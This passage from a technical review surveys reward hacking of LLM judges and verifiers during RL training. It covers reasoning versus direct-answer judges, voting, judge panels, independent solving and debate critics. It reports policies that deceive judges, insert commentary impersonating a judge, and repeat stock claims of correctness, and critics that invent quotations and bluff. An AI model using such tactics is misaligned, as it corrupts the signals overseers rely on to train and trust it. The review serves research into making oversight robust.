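Liu, Yu and colleagues found that policies trained with reasoning judges got the highest scores from their reference evaluator, though the policies earned those scores largely through deception. Their experiment differs from the creative-writing experiment in almost every part of its design.

| | Liu, Yu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
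| Task | General chatbot requests | Short stories |
| Reference evaluator | gpt-oss-120b, which reasons | Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, which doesn't |
| Direct-answer judges | Fine-tuned on its scores | Fine-tuned on its verdicts |
| Reasoning judges | Imitated its reasoning, then GRPO | GRPO on its verdicts only |
| Policy training | GRPO, usually on scores from 0 to 9 | Online DPO on the better of two stories |
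| Length | Up to 1,200 steps | About 460 steps |
| Judges behind the higher-rated policies | Reasoning | Direct-answer |

In both experiments, the winning judges had the same format as the reference evaluator. In the chatbot experiment, they were also trained on the evaluator's reasoning, and this produced most of the gain from training. The GRPO stage that followed mainly reduced malformed output, from 5–10% of judgments to under 1%. In the creative-writing experiment, the reference evaluator produced no reasoning to train on.

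This pattern suggests that policies get high ratings when the judge that trained them reaches its verdicts in much the same way as the evaluator. The judge and evaluator would then make the same errors on unfamiliar answers, as gpt-oss-120b and the judges trained on its reasoning seem to have done. This is an inference from the two designs, and neither paper tested it.

Raychev and colleagues propose a related mechanism for their own result. On stories unlike its training data, a judge may revert to the preferences of the model it was fine-tuned from. If the reference evaluator does the same, direct-answer judges could agree with it because they share those underlying preferences. They too offer this as an untested hypothesis.

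Some evidence shows that judges favour models similar to themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language-model judges gave higher scores to models that behaved like them, even after accounting for accuracy. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much judges favoured models trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. The bias averaged 23.6% when the judge had generated the data, 8.9% when another model from its series had, and 2.8% when the data came from a different series. But these papers concern the similarity of whole models. Every model in the creative-writing experiment came from the Qwen3 family, so similarity within a family can't alone explain why one format did better than the other.

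Sharing the reference evaluator's format doesn't seem to be enough either. Before training, the direct-answer judge in creative writing shared that format and still produced the lower peak. In the chatbot experiment, reasoning judges that had learned only from gpt-oss-120b's scores shared its format, and the policies trained with them were over-optimised.

Zhang, Li and colleagues' experiment comes closest to changing only the judge's format. They trained policies with the same untrained judges, which wrote a critique before the verdict, only the verdict, or the verdict before a critique. gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, rated the resulting policies. If sharing a format with this evaluator were decisive, critique-first judges should have produced higher-scoring policies than verdict-only judges. Policies trained with critique-first judges had the higher average score in seven of 16 comparisons,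 the lower in eight, and tied in one.

Placing the critique after the verdict gave the best average in 12 of the 16 cases. This is odd, because a critique can't change a verdict the judge has already written. The instruction to write a critique may have influenced the verdict, or some of the differences may be noise, since many were about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the two judges, gpt-oss-20b, is a reasoning model, so it may have reasoned before its visible output in all three formats.

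If similarity to the reference evaluator matters, it is probably similarity in how the judges learned to reach their verdicts. In creative writing, the direct-answer judges were fine-tuned in the same way as the evaluator, on the same kind of story pairs. In the chatbot experiment, the successful judges learned to reproduce the evaluator's reasoning. This explanation fits the main results of both experiments. But if direct-answer judges work more like the evaluator in creative writing, they might be expected to agree with it more often on fixed pairs, and they agreed with it less often. The similarity would have to matter mainly on unfamiliar stories, as the fallback hypothesis assumes. The explanation also doesn't account for why one reasoning judge would train better policies than a later version of itself.

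### A rival explanation

Training on verdicts alone may damage a judge's reasoning, regardless of who evaluates the policies. A judge that guesses between two stories is right half the time, so GRPO will often reward a chain of thought that has nothing to do with the stories' merits. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models often made the right choice between two responses for flawed reasons, whereas in mathematics they seldom reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning.

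In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured what share of human annotators' reasons a judge also gave. GRPO training that rewarded only the verdict lowered this share from 24% to 17% in creative writing and from 25% to 21% on a broader set of tasks. Reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% of those the judge gave.

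They then trained another judge with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{reasons}} \times R_{\text{verdict}}$$

so that a right verdict earned little unless the reasons matched those of the annotators. The match rose to 37% on the broader set and to 25% in creative writing. Policies trained with this judge scored 69.1% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, compared with 62.0% for the judge trained on verdicts alone. Because the reasons came from people, the gain is less likely to come from copying an evaluator's weaknesses. The better-taught judge was also more accurate on static benchmarks, however, and deceptive answers had already done well on Arena-Hard-V2 in the chatbot experiment.

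This explanation accounts for why reasoning judges trained only on verdicts failed in both experiments. It doesn't explain why direct-answer judges did well with stories and badly with chatbot requests, but the amount of training might. The creative-writing policies wrote about 177,000 stories in 460 steps. The chatbot policies wrote at least 1.2 million answers in 1,200 steps, and those trained by direct-answer judges improved before they declined. The creative-writing runs may have ended too early for a similar decline.

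Another test by Raychev and colleagues is consistent with this. They varied $\beta$ with a direct-answer judge, and the loosest setting, 0.002, produced the best policy, which peaked at 1,122, compared with about 378 at the tightest setting, 0.1. If the judge had already been close to collapse, giving the policy more freedom should have worsened the results.

### An experiment that could decide

A direct test would vary the reference evaluator's format as well as the judge's. Researchers could fine-tune one base model on the same human votes to produce two reference evaluators, one that reasons and one that doesn't. Each evaluator would label the same pairs of stories, and the researchers would train direct-answer and reasoning judges of the same size on each set of labels. They would then use every judge to train policies in several runs of the same algorithm, each long enough that they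 would expect direct-answer judges to fail.

Let $w_r$ be the share of comparisons that the policy from the reasoning judge wins against the policy from the direct-answer judge, when evaluator $r$ both labelled the training data and rates the results. If a shared way of judging decides the outcome, the winner should change with the evaluator:

$$w_{\text{reasoning}} > \tfrac{1}{2} > w_{\text{direct}}$$

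If training only on verdicts makes reasoning judges worse, they should lose under both evaluators. To separate the effect of the reasoning's format from that of its content, some reasoning judges should be trained on the reasoning evaluator's chains of thought, and others on an unrelated model's chains that reach the same verdicts. If only the judges trained on the evaluator's chains had an advantage, that would suggest they share its weaknesses. People would also have to read the stories without knowing which judge had trained the policy, because two evaluators trained on the same votes could make the same mistakes.

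Raychev and colleagues once used a reasoning model as the reference evaluator, in a side experiment on general questions, but the judges there were untrained, and only a plot of the results survives, without the exact numbers. They suggest a check of the fallback hypothesis that needs no new policies. It would compare the reference evaluator's verdicts with those of the original Qwen3-32B on human stories and on stories from early and late in training. If the two models agree more as the stories become less familiar, the evaluator is probably falling back on its old preferences.

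## Repeated judging, larger judges and panels

A generative verifier that samples its reasoning can reach different verdicts on the same candidate, so a developer can run it many times and combine the verdicts. Repeating a scalar verifier is pointless because it gives the same candidate the same score every time. Whether combining verdicts makes a generative verifier harder to exploit depends on what causes its errors.

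### Random error and error tied to the candidate

Suppose that the score from the $k$th judgment of a candidate $y$ is

$$s_k(y) = q(y) + b(y) + \varepsilon_k$$

Here $q(y)$ is the candidate's true quality, $b(y)$ is the verifier's average error on that candidate, and $\varepsilon_k$ is random error that varies between judgments. Averaging $K$ judgments divides the typical size of the random error by $\sqrt{K}$, so averaging over 32 chains of thought leaves less than a fifth of it. Averaging over more chains does not change the average error $b(y)$.

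An occasional arithmetic slip in a chain of thought adds to $\varepsilon_k$. A misconception that appears in most of the verifier's chains, or a passage in the candidate that changes the verdict in most of them, adds to $b(y)$. A scalar verifier has only the second kind of error. The first kind comes from sampling chains, and averaging over them partly removes it.

### Lucky draws among noisy scores

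Best-of-N partly selects for random error, so the winning candidate tends to be worse than its score suggests. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calls this the optimizer's curse. Auctions have the same problem. When students bid for a jar worth $8.00, the winning bid averaged $10.01.

Suppose that a verifier's random error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. If it judges 16 equally good candidates once each, the highest score will be about 1.8 points too high on average. With 100 candidates, it will be 2.5 points too high. If one of the 16 is a point better than the rest, it gets the highest score only 26% of the time. This rises to 97% if the verifier judges every candidate 16 times and averages the scores.

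*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measures the effect in systems that propose rewrites and keep whichever one scores best on a small test. With 16 test items, the winner's advantage on fresh items was 1% to 51% of its advantage on the items used to select it. Shrinking the measured advantages by an estimate of their reliability brought their average to within 0.6 points of the fresh result, compared with 5.0 points without the correction. Shrinking makes the estimate of the winner's quality more accurate, but it doesn't change which candidate wins if every score shrinks by the same proportion.

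Averaging has a limit when the errors are correlated. If $J$ judgments have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the variance of their mean is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

The $J$ judgments are therefore worth only $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent ones, which never exceeds $1/\rho$. When one verifier judges repeatedly, $\rho$ is the share of the error variance that comes from $b(y)$. If that share is half, 32 judgments are worth 1.9 independent ones.

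*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) bounds the effect of this variance on selection. Let $v$ be the variance of the averaged error across candidates. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the highest of $N$ scores overstates the chosen candidate's quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log N}$ on average, apart from any error that affects all answers to the prompt equally. The quality lost by not choosing the best candidate is at most twice that. Averaging cannot lower $v$ below the variance of the errors tied to the candidates themselves. The bound also assumes that the candidates come from the distribution on which $v$ was measured, or at least that the errors don't develop greater variance or heavier tails during the search. A policy in training can violate that assumption.

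### What a majority vote amplifies

Many systems count verdicts instead of averaging scores. If a verifier accepts a candidate with probability $p$ on each judgment, a majority of 15 accepts it with probability

$$\sum_{j=8}^{15}\binom{15}{j}p^j(1-p)^{15-j}$$

The vote makes the verifier's more common verdict more likely, even when that verdict is wrong. A wrong candidate that the verifier accepts 30% of the time passes the vote only 5% of the time, but one that it accepts 60% of the time passes 79% of the time.

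Suppose that a policy can't yet solve a problem, and that 90% of its wrong answers are of the 30% kind and 10% are of the 60% kind. After each round, developers train the policy to reproduce the mix of answers that the verifier accepted. The table shows the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

| | Single verdict | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 12% |
| After one round | 35% | 52% |
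| After two rounds | 39% | 76% |

Voting looks much safer than a single verdict on the policy's original answers. But under voting, persuasive answers are about 16 times as likely to earn a reward as the other kind, compared with twice as likely under a single verdict. The policy therefore shifts to persuasive answers faster, and the voting verifier accepts more of them than a single verdict would.

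A developer can require more than a simple majority. If all 15 verdicts must be positive, a wrong candidate that the verifier accepts in 60% of individual verdicts passes less than 0.1% of the time. But a correct candidate that it accepts in 95% of individual verdicts passes only 46% of the time, and so does a wrong candidate with the same acceptance rate.

Iyengar gives the exact condition under which voting backfires for a system that submits a random accepted answer. Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the shares of correct and wrong answers that a majority of $k$ judgments accepts. With unlimited attempts, voting makes the submitted answers less accurate than a single judgment would if and only if

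$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

so a vote can accept more wrong answers and still help, provided that it increases the acceptance of correct answers by a larger factor. Iyengar tested this by sending each call to a random one of eight language-model judges. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine multiplied the acceptance of wrong answers by 1.052 and that of correct ones by 1.026, but the measured success rate hardly changed. On the science questions in GPQA, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points with 64 attempts.

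The calls went to different judges, so this doesn't measure repeated chains from one verifier. Chains from one model probably share more errors than different models do, which would make voting among them less useful. The two hypotheses about reasoning also predict different effects of voting. If reasoning checks content and the remaining mistakes are slips, well under half of the chains should accept most wrong answers, and voting should reject those answers. If a fluent argument sways most chains, voting should make the verifier easier to exploit.

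### Larger judges

Averaging can't reduce $b(y)$, but a better judge might have a smaller one. Wang's GSM8K experiments, where a larger Qwen judge slowed exploitation, also included judges from other families. Wang trained 12 pairings of a judge with a policy of 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters. Each judge's score came from the difference between its logits for "Yes" and "No", with no reasoning.

For each pairing, Wang measured how well the judge initially told answers apart, as the probability that it scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The depth of exploitation was

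$$h = \frac{\text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_0}{1-\text{FPR}_0}$$

where $\text{FPR}_0$ is the false-positive rate before training and $\text{FPR}$ is the rate later on. This is 0 if training changes nothing and 1 if the judge ends up accepting every wrong answer. Judges that initially discriminated better were exploited less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14).

The best judge was still far from safe. With the smaller policy, the false-positive rate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 16% to 47%, a depth of 0.37. Judges of similar size from other families did worse, with the rate rising from 28% to 76% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 27% to 89% for OLMo-2-7B.

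One wrong answer that Qwen2.5-7B accepted from the larger policy was to a problem about three children who drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out each number correctly but added them to get 31 instead of 41, and the judge scored the answer 0.82. A verifier that wrote out the sum might well have caught the mistake, so these results don't show how deeply a policy could exploit a reasoning judge of the same size.

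Wang tested whether the judge's own skill matters or only its lead over the policy. Two comparisons chosen in advance suggest that the lead is not all that matters. In one, the skill gap was wider between a 0.5-billion-parameter policy and a 3-billion-parameter judge than between a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter judge, yet exploitation reached the halfway mark about 3.5 times sooner with the first pair. The other comparison had a similar result.

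However, the 12 pairings can't formally separate the two explanations. Wang calculated the gap from the judge's discrimination and the policy's accuracy, and with only two policies, the gap and the judge's skill mostly rise and fall together. The pairings also share judges and policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. Only one judge was smaller than its policy. It came from a different family and solved problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges clearly weaker than the models they judge.

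Experiments on image and video generation have used even larger judges. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained judges with 1 to 26 billion parameters to compare two images, using the probability of "yes" as the reward. They report that larger judges led to better images and were more resistant to reward hacking. As evidence of this resistance, they report that rewards stayed more varied late in training with larger judges, whereas with smaller judges the policy settled into producing uniform, high-scoring images. They also found more variety with a 2-billion-parameter generative judge than with a regression model of the same size.

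However, variety is a weak test of resistance, because a policy could exploit a judge with many different images, and scores from the two kinds of judge may not have comparable spreads. The results also don't show that reasoning at the time of judgment helps. The judges learned from written explanations, but Wu and colleagues had them give the verdict first during policy training. Longer reasoning, another way to use more computation on a judge, reduced over-optimisation in the chatbot experiment, at least when the judges had learned the reasoning from the reference evaluator.

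### How many votes a panel is worth

Different models may make different errors on the same candidate, so a panel can reduce errors that repeated judging by one model can't. The benefit depends on how often the models make errors on the same candidates.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on language inference, where a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula for correlated judgments, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. On that dataset, the panel was 72.0% accurate and its best member 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best member was 6.5 percentage points more accurate than the panel.

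The panel's models were still not independent when they used chains of thought. But the correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators chose, and the annotators disagreed on many items, so the result may overstate how often judges fail together on problems with a definite answer.

Disagreement among judges can't reveal the errors they share. Afrin and Shihab prove that adding any amount to a candidate's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. So a panel that overrates an answer by three points produces the same scores as a panel that correctly rates an answer that is three points better. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence from outside the panel, such as an answer key.

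### Training against a panel

In Zhou's self-play experiment, a panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B accepted an answer only if all three models approved it. The panel accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% after. The average after training over three runs was higher, at 65%.

A panel that must agree unanimously can't accept more answers than its strictest member does. Llama, the strictest member, accepted 57% of the trained policy's wrong answers on its own, and adding the other two judges lowered that rate by less than two percentage points.

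If the three judges erred independently, the panel's false-positive rate would be the product of their individual rates, which is 24% before training and 47% afterwards. Shared errors therefore account for much of the panel's weakness on the original answers. After training, the main problem was that two of the three judges each accepted more than 90% of the wrong answers.

Zhou then used the panel's unanimous verdict as the reward for training the policy. The share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy didn't change. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which wasn't used in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. When the policy had trained only on its own verdicts, Qwen3-14B's share rose from 57% to 77% on a larger set of problems.

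A unanimous reward may have this effect because the policy earns nothing for a trick that fools only one judge. The policy learns the errors that all three accept, which are the most likely to fool a fourth. But the fourth judge came from the same model family as one of the three, so the test doesn't show how well such errors transfer to an unrelated model.

### The shared-signal argument

Zhou explains the failure with a proposition about judges that respond to a common signal. Let $s$ be how plausible a wrong answer looks, and let $q_i(s)$ be the probability that judge $i$ accepts it. The proposition assumes that $q_i(s)$ never falls as $s$ rises and that, once $s$ is fixed, the judges' verdicts are independent. The false-positive rate of a unanimous panel is then at least as high as the product of its members' rates:

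$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_i q_i(s)\Big] \;\ge\; \prod_i \mathbb{E}\big[q_i(s)\big]$$

Suppose that half of the wrong answers look implausible and each of three judges accepts 20% of them, while the other half look plausible and each judge accepts 80%. Each judge's overall false-positive rate is 50%. If the judges' errors were independent across all wrong answers, a panel that accepts an answer only when all three judges do would have a false-positive rate of 12.5%. If their errors are independent only within each half, the panel's rate is $(0.2^3 + 0.8^3)/2$, or 26%. If training then makes every wrong answer plausible, the rate rises to 51%.

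The argument extends to any rule under which an extra "Yes" can't turn acceptance into rejection, including a majority vote. Under these rules, the chance of acceptance never falls as plausibility rises. The panel becomes nearly certain to accept when all its judges do.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that all the judges respond to a single signal. If one judge responds to a tidy layout and another to the arithmetic, a policy that improves only the layout will fool the first but not the second. The proposition also sets no limit on how strict a judge can be. If one member accepts at most 5% of wrong answers, however plausible they look, a panel that requires unanimity will also accept at most 5%.

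Evidence is mixed on how far judges share weaknesses. Wang gave Llama-3.2-3B the wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges in training. Answers that had fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter judge fooled Llama little or no more than ordinary wrong answers did, with depths of 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies. Answers that had fooled the two larger judges partly transferred to Llama, with depths from 0.07 to 0.36, though some of these figures include correct answers that the scoring program misread. Exploits of a weak judge may therefore be more specific to that judge, while errors that fool a stronger judge may also look plausible to other judges.

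Averaging over a panel has also failed in reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K without an answer key, using the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. When the policy served as its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training on the correct answers. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, as the policy began to repeat its final answer and use stock phrases asserting that it was right.

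They then averaged the log-probabilities from four models, each from a different developer. Averaging logarithms gives low probabilities extra weight. If three judges assign "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth assigns 0.1, the result is equivalent to a probability of 0.52, compared with an ordinary average of 0.70. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. Showing the judge the correct answer on only 1% of training prompts did more to prevent the collapse than adding judges.

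The reference-free reward was useful for a time, unlike in Zhou's and Wang's experiments. This may be because the policy could already solve most of the problems once it learned to reason through them in the required format, so at first it could easily get high scores from the judge by answering correctly.

### Panels and ordinary candidates

Panels do better when the policy that writes the answers has not been trained on their scores. Afrin and Shihab had five judges score 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems. Selecting by the average of the five scores gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than selecting by a single judge's score did, on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The average also overstated the quality of the selected answers less. More elaborate ways of weighting the judges did no better than a plain average. The policy was very weak, and only 41% of the problems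 had a correct answer among the 32, so no method could gain much.

A panel also removed some errors on the programs from Zhou's earlier test, which the policy wrote without training against any judge. The strictest of three judges accepted 26% of the wrong programs, and 16% passed all three. That 16% was still 2.4 times the share expected if the judges' errors were independent, even though the judges had room to reason at length.

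A verifier's benefit also depends on which model produced the candidates. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, using chains of thought for both solving and judging. They measured a verifier's benefit as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the solver's accuracy. This difference is the most that resampling until the verifier accepts an answer could add to accuracy. Models gained most from verifiers in other model families and least from judging their own answers. Training models to reason better made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers, but more useful as judges of other families.

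In a comparison of 12 of the models, verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the solver's solutions resembled their own. This supports choosing a judge from another family. The size of the benefit is less certain, because a strong model has little room to improve on its own answers and more room to improve on those of weaker models from other families. Qwen3 models also checked their work in 96% of their solutions without being asked, so a second check by the same model had less to add. Lu and colleagues didn't train solvers against the verifiers, so their results can't show whether the advantage would last under such training.

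The panel with the strongest results has members that never read the candidates. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested a method in which several models each solve the problem once, and the system picks the candidate whose final answer has the most support among them. The table shows the accuracy of selecting from 12 candidates written by Qwen3-235B. The trained verifiers include scalar models and ThinkPRM, the generative process verifier.

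| Selection method | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among the candidates | 36.7% | 95.2% | 33.3% |
| One model scoring the candidates | 30.0% | 93.2% | 26.3% |
| Best of four trained verifiers | 56.7% | 95.6% | 32.3% |
| Jury of different models | 56.7% | 96.6% | 35.9% |
| Perfect selection | 56.7% | 98.6% | 53.0% |

On the AIME set, which has only 30 problems, the jury beats the majority vote by six problems. Its leads over the best trained verifier on the other two sets could be due to chance. Liu also notes that a jury may not beat its strongest member when the members differ greatly in skill.

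Jurors can still make the same mistake. They all gave the same wrong answer on 3% of GPQA questions, 14% of MMLU-Pro questions and none of the AIME problems. Several of the shared GPQA errors came from a common convention, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit. Because the jurors never see the policy's solution, it can't persuade them, and a policy trained against them could gain only from wrong answers that they would reach themselves. In Zhou's panel, by contrast, every judge read the policy's solution and could be swayed by it.

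## Independent solving, opposing critics and training on deceptive solutions

A verifier that solves a problem without reading the candidate solution, as Liu's jurors did, can't be persuaded by it. But hiding the candidate may not be necessary if the verifier commits to its own answer before comparing the two. Two other remedies let the verifier judge the candidate as usual, but either add a critic that argues against the candidate or train the verifier on wrong solutions built to fool it.

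### Committing to an answer first

Zhou tested the first remedy on wrong answers that Qwen3-4B had learned to produce in self-play. The judge, also Qwen3-4B, still saw the candidate but had to write its own answer first, and could accept the candidate only if the two matched. Its false-positive rate was 1.2%, compared with 71.9% when Zhou had only told it to recompute the answer. The judge's own answer was correct 97% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B also improved, with the difference between its true-positive and false-positive rates rising from 0.08 to 0.91.

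Hiding the candidate from Qwen3-4B worked equally well. The model then accepted 97% of the correct answers and about 1% of the wrong ones over all 1,319 test problems, both before and after self-play.

Zhou also used this independent solving as the reward in self-play. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Qwen3-4B also judged wrong answers from two runs in which the policy, Gemma-3-12B, had learned to exploit an ordinary judge. It accepted 62% and 64% of them when it scored them directly, but only 0.5% and 1% when it had to solve the problems first. Training with the new reward prevented the exploitation but didn't make the policies more accurate at mathematics.

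Zhou concludes that what matters is whether the judge commits to its own answer first, but the GSM8K comparison also changed how much the judge could write. The ordinary judge had almost no room to reason, while the independent solver in the Gemma experiment had 2,048 tokens and used extended reasoning. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having enough tokens to do the arithmetic, and an ordinary reasoning verifier might achieve that part too.

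### The bound from the verifier's own errors

Let $g$ be the correct answer, $a$ the candidate's answer and $S$ the answer that the verifier commits to. The verifier accepts only if $S=a$. When the candidate is wrong, $S=a$ means that the verifier is wrong as well, so

$$\text{FPR} = P(S=a \mid a\neq g) \;\le\; P(S\neq g \mid a\neq g)$$

The right-hand side is the verifier's own error rate on the problems the policy gets wrong. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, so Zhou sets a ceiling of about 7%. The measured rate of 1.2% is lower because the verifier must make the same mistake as the policy, not just get the same problem wrong.

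The inequality holds even if the candidate influences the verifier's answer. If the candidate has no influence, a developer can measure the verifier's error rate without showing it any candidates and assume the same rate applies when it sees them.

The ceiling can also rise during training. Suppose that the policy learns to give exactly the verifier's answer to every problem. It will then be wrong only on the 7% of problems that the verifier gets wrong, and the verifier will accept all of those answers, a false-positive rate of 100%. The total harm is still limited, because

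$$P(a\neq g \text{ and accepted}) \;\le\; P(S\neq g)$$

In this example, accepted wrong answers can never exceed 7% of all answers. An ordinary judge sets no such limit, and in Zhou's original experiment accepted wrong answers grew to more than 70% of the policy's output.

Zhou also uses the bound to detect whether a candidate has influenced a judge. A judge that solved each problem and compared answers should accept at most 7% of wrong answers, so an acceptance rate of 71.9% is an excess of $\Delta = 0.649$. Zhou proves that at least $2\Delta^2 = 0.84$ nats of information, or 1.2 bits, must have passed from the candidate into the judge's own answer. The calculation assumes that the judge followed the instruction to solve the problem. If it had no room to do so, the excess shows only that it skipped that step.

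### When the verifier can't solve the problem

The bound is useless if the verifier is usually wrong. In a second test, Zhou had judges commit to a solution before scoring programs written by Qwen3-1.7B. The table shows the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate for the program selected from 16 candidates.

| Judge | Ordinary judging | Commits to a sketch of an algorithm | Commits to a complete program |
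|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3-4B | not reported | 0.308 | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | 0.227 | 0.231 |
| Qwen3-14B | not reported | 0.225 | 0.197 |

Committing to its own solution first helped the 8-billion-parameter judge and slightly hurt the smallest one, whose solutions were mostly wrong. The ordinary judges had plenty of room to reason in this test, so lack of room is a less likely explanation for these results than for those on GSM8K. However, the committing judges got a further 24,576 tokens for their own solutions.

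A substantial gap remained even with the larger judges. Two correct programs can look completely different, so a judge can't check a candidate by looking for an exact match with its own solution. It has to assess whether the two agree, and the candidate can influence that assessment.

One objection to independent solving is that a verifier able to solve the problem could simply answer it. In best-of-N, choosing the candidate that matches the verifier's answer means submitting the verifier's answer. Independent solving also lowers the true-positive rate, because a correct candidate passes only if the verifier finds the same answer. If a verifier can solve only 60% of the problems that a stronger policy solves, it will reject the policy's correct answers to the other 40%. This loses the main advantage of verification, that checking an answer can be easier than finding one.

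Agreement between two solvers is informative even when neither is reliable. Suppose a policy and a verifier each solve 60% of problems, independently, and give the same wrong answer in a tenth of the cases where both are wrong. They agree on a correct answer for 36% of problems and on a wrong one for 1.6%, so 96% of the answers they agree on are correct. A developer could use agreement to filter training data or to decide when to withhold an answer. The benefit shrinks if the two models tend to make the same errors. In Gozel's interval-merging task, the judge tended to make the same error itself, so committing to its own answer first would often have led it to accept the wrong solution.

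Proofs and open-ended work are even harder to judge by comparing answers. Every attempted proof of a theorem ends with the same statement, so matching conclusions would accept all of them. Matching steps wouldn't work either, because two valid proofs may have none in common. An essay has no answer to match. Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit to a rubric or a set of executable tests before reading the candidate, but hasn't tried this. A rubric would protect only the qualities it lists, which was also the weakness of the rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment.

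### Adding a critic

If the verifier can't solve the problem, a stronger model can point out errors for it to check. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using reinforcement learning on competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a smaller judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The judge could solve 67% of the test problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

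The same policy wrote a solution as the solver and a short attack on that solution as the critic. The judge, which had no answer key, then decided eight times whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward $r$ was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was $1-r$. In a three-turn version, the solver also wrote a rebuttal.

The researchers used the answer key only to measure the policy's accuracy and the judge's reliability. For reliability, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

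$$\text{MCC} = (t-f)\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{s(1-s)}}$$

Here $t$ and $f$ are the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates, $p$ is the share of answers that are correct, and $s$ is the share the judge accepts. The coefficient is 1 when the judge is always right and 0 when its verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

| What the judge reads | Reliability of the standard judge | Policy's peak accuracy | Reliability of the judge without reasoning |
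|---|---|---|---|
| Solution | Fell steadily | 72.6% | Fell fastest |
| Solution and critique | Stayed stable for much longer | 74.7% | Fell more slowly |
| Solution, critique and rebuttal | No better than with two turns | not reported | Most stable |

Training on the answer key gave a peak accuracy of 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the difference between the ordinary judge and the key. The two-point gain is small, and the statistical test overstates its certainty by treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with a critic but declined without one. This result is more useful than the gain because a developer who has no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

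Part of this stability may come from slower learning. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. But matches between earlier and later versions of the two roles suggest that both had largely stopped improving after 40% of the training steps, and the judge remained reliable well beyond that point. Single-player training at the lower learning rate would test this explanation better.

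### What reasoning contributed

Without a critic, the policy learned to exploit the standard judge, even though the judge could reason at length. The policy added commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such commentary when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Over the whole run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The judge repeated the policy's steps and accepted unjustified claims, much as the persuasion hypothesis predicts.

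Kenton and colleagues also found that what a policy learns from a judge carries over to new problems more easily than what it learns from an answer key, with a much smaller gap between rewards on training and unseen problems. They suggest that a language model's weaknesses may be similar across all questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, some of a reasoning judge's errors are shared across many problems, not only those that are hard for it.

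The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible reply to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the policy exploited this judge even faster than the standard one. When both judges received critiques, the weakened judge was still much less reliable. Reasoning therefore slowed the exploitation but didn't prevent it. Because the judge kept the same weights, this test isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparisons between judges with different training. It doesn't show how a judge trained to answer directly would have done, since this one had lost a step it normally relied on.

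A third turn made up for much of the missing reasoning. Training with the weakened judge, a critique and a rebuttal produced a policy almost as accurate as training with the standard judge and a critique alone.

### Critics that mislead

The critic is rewarded for winning, so it too can learn to mislead the judge. Kenton and colleagues told the critic to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did. Some critiques identified real gaps in the reasoning, and others quibbled over the wording of the problem. Against the judge without reasoning, the critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed the solver had misread the problem, and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. These tactics easily swayed the judge. When the solver could reply, it adopted a similar style, but the judge then paid more attention to the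 mathematics.

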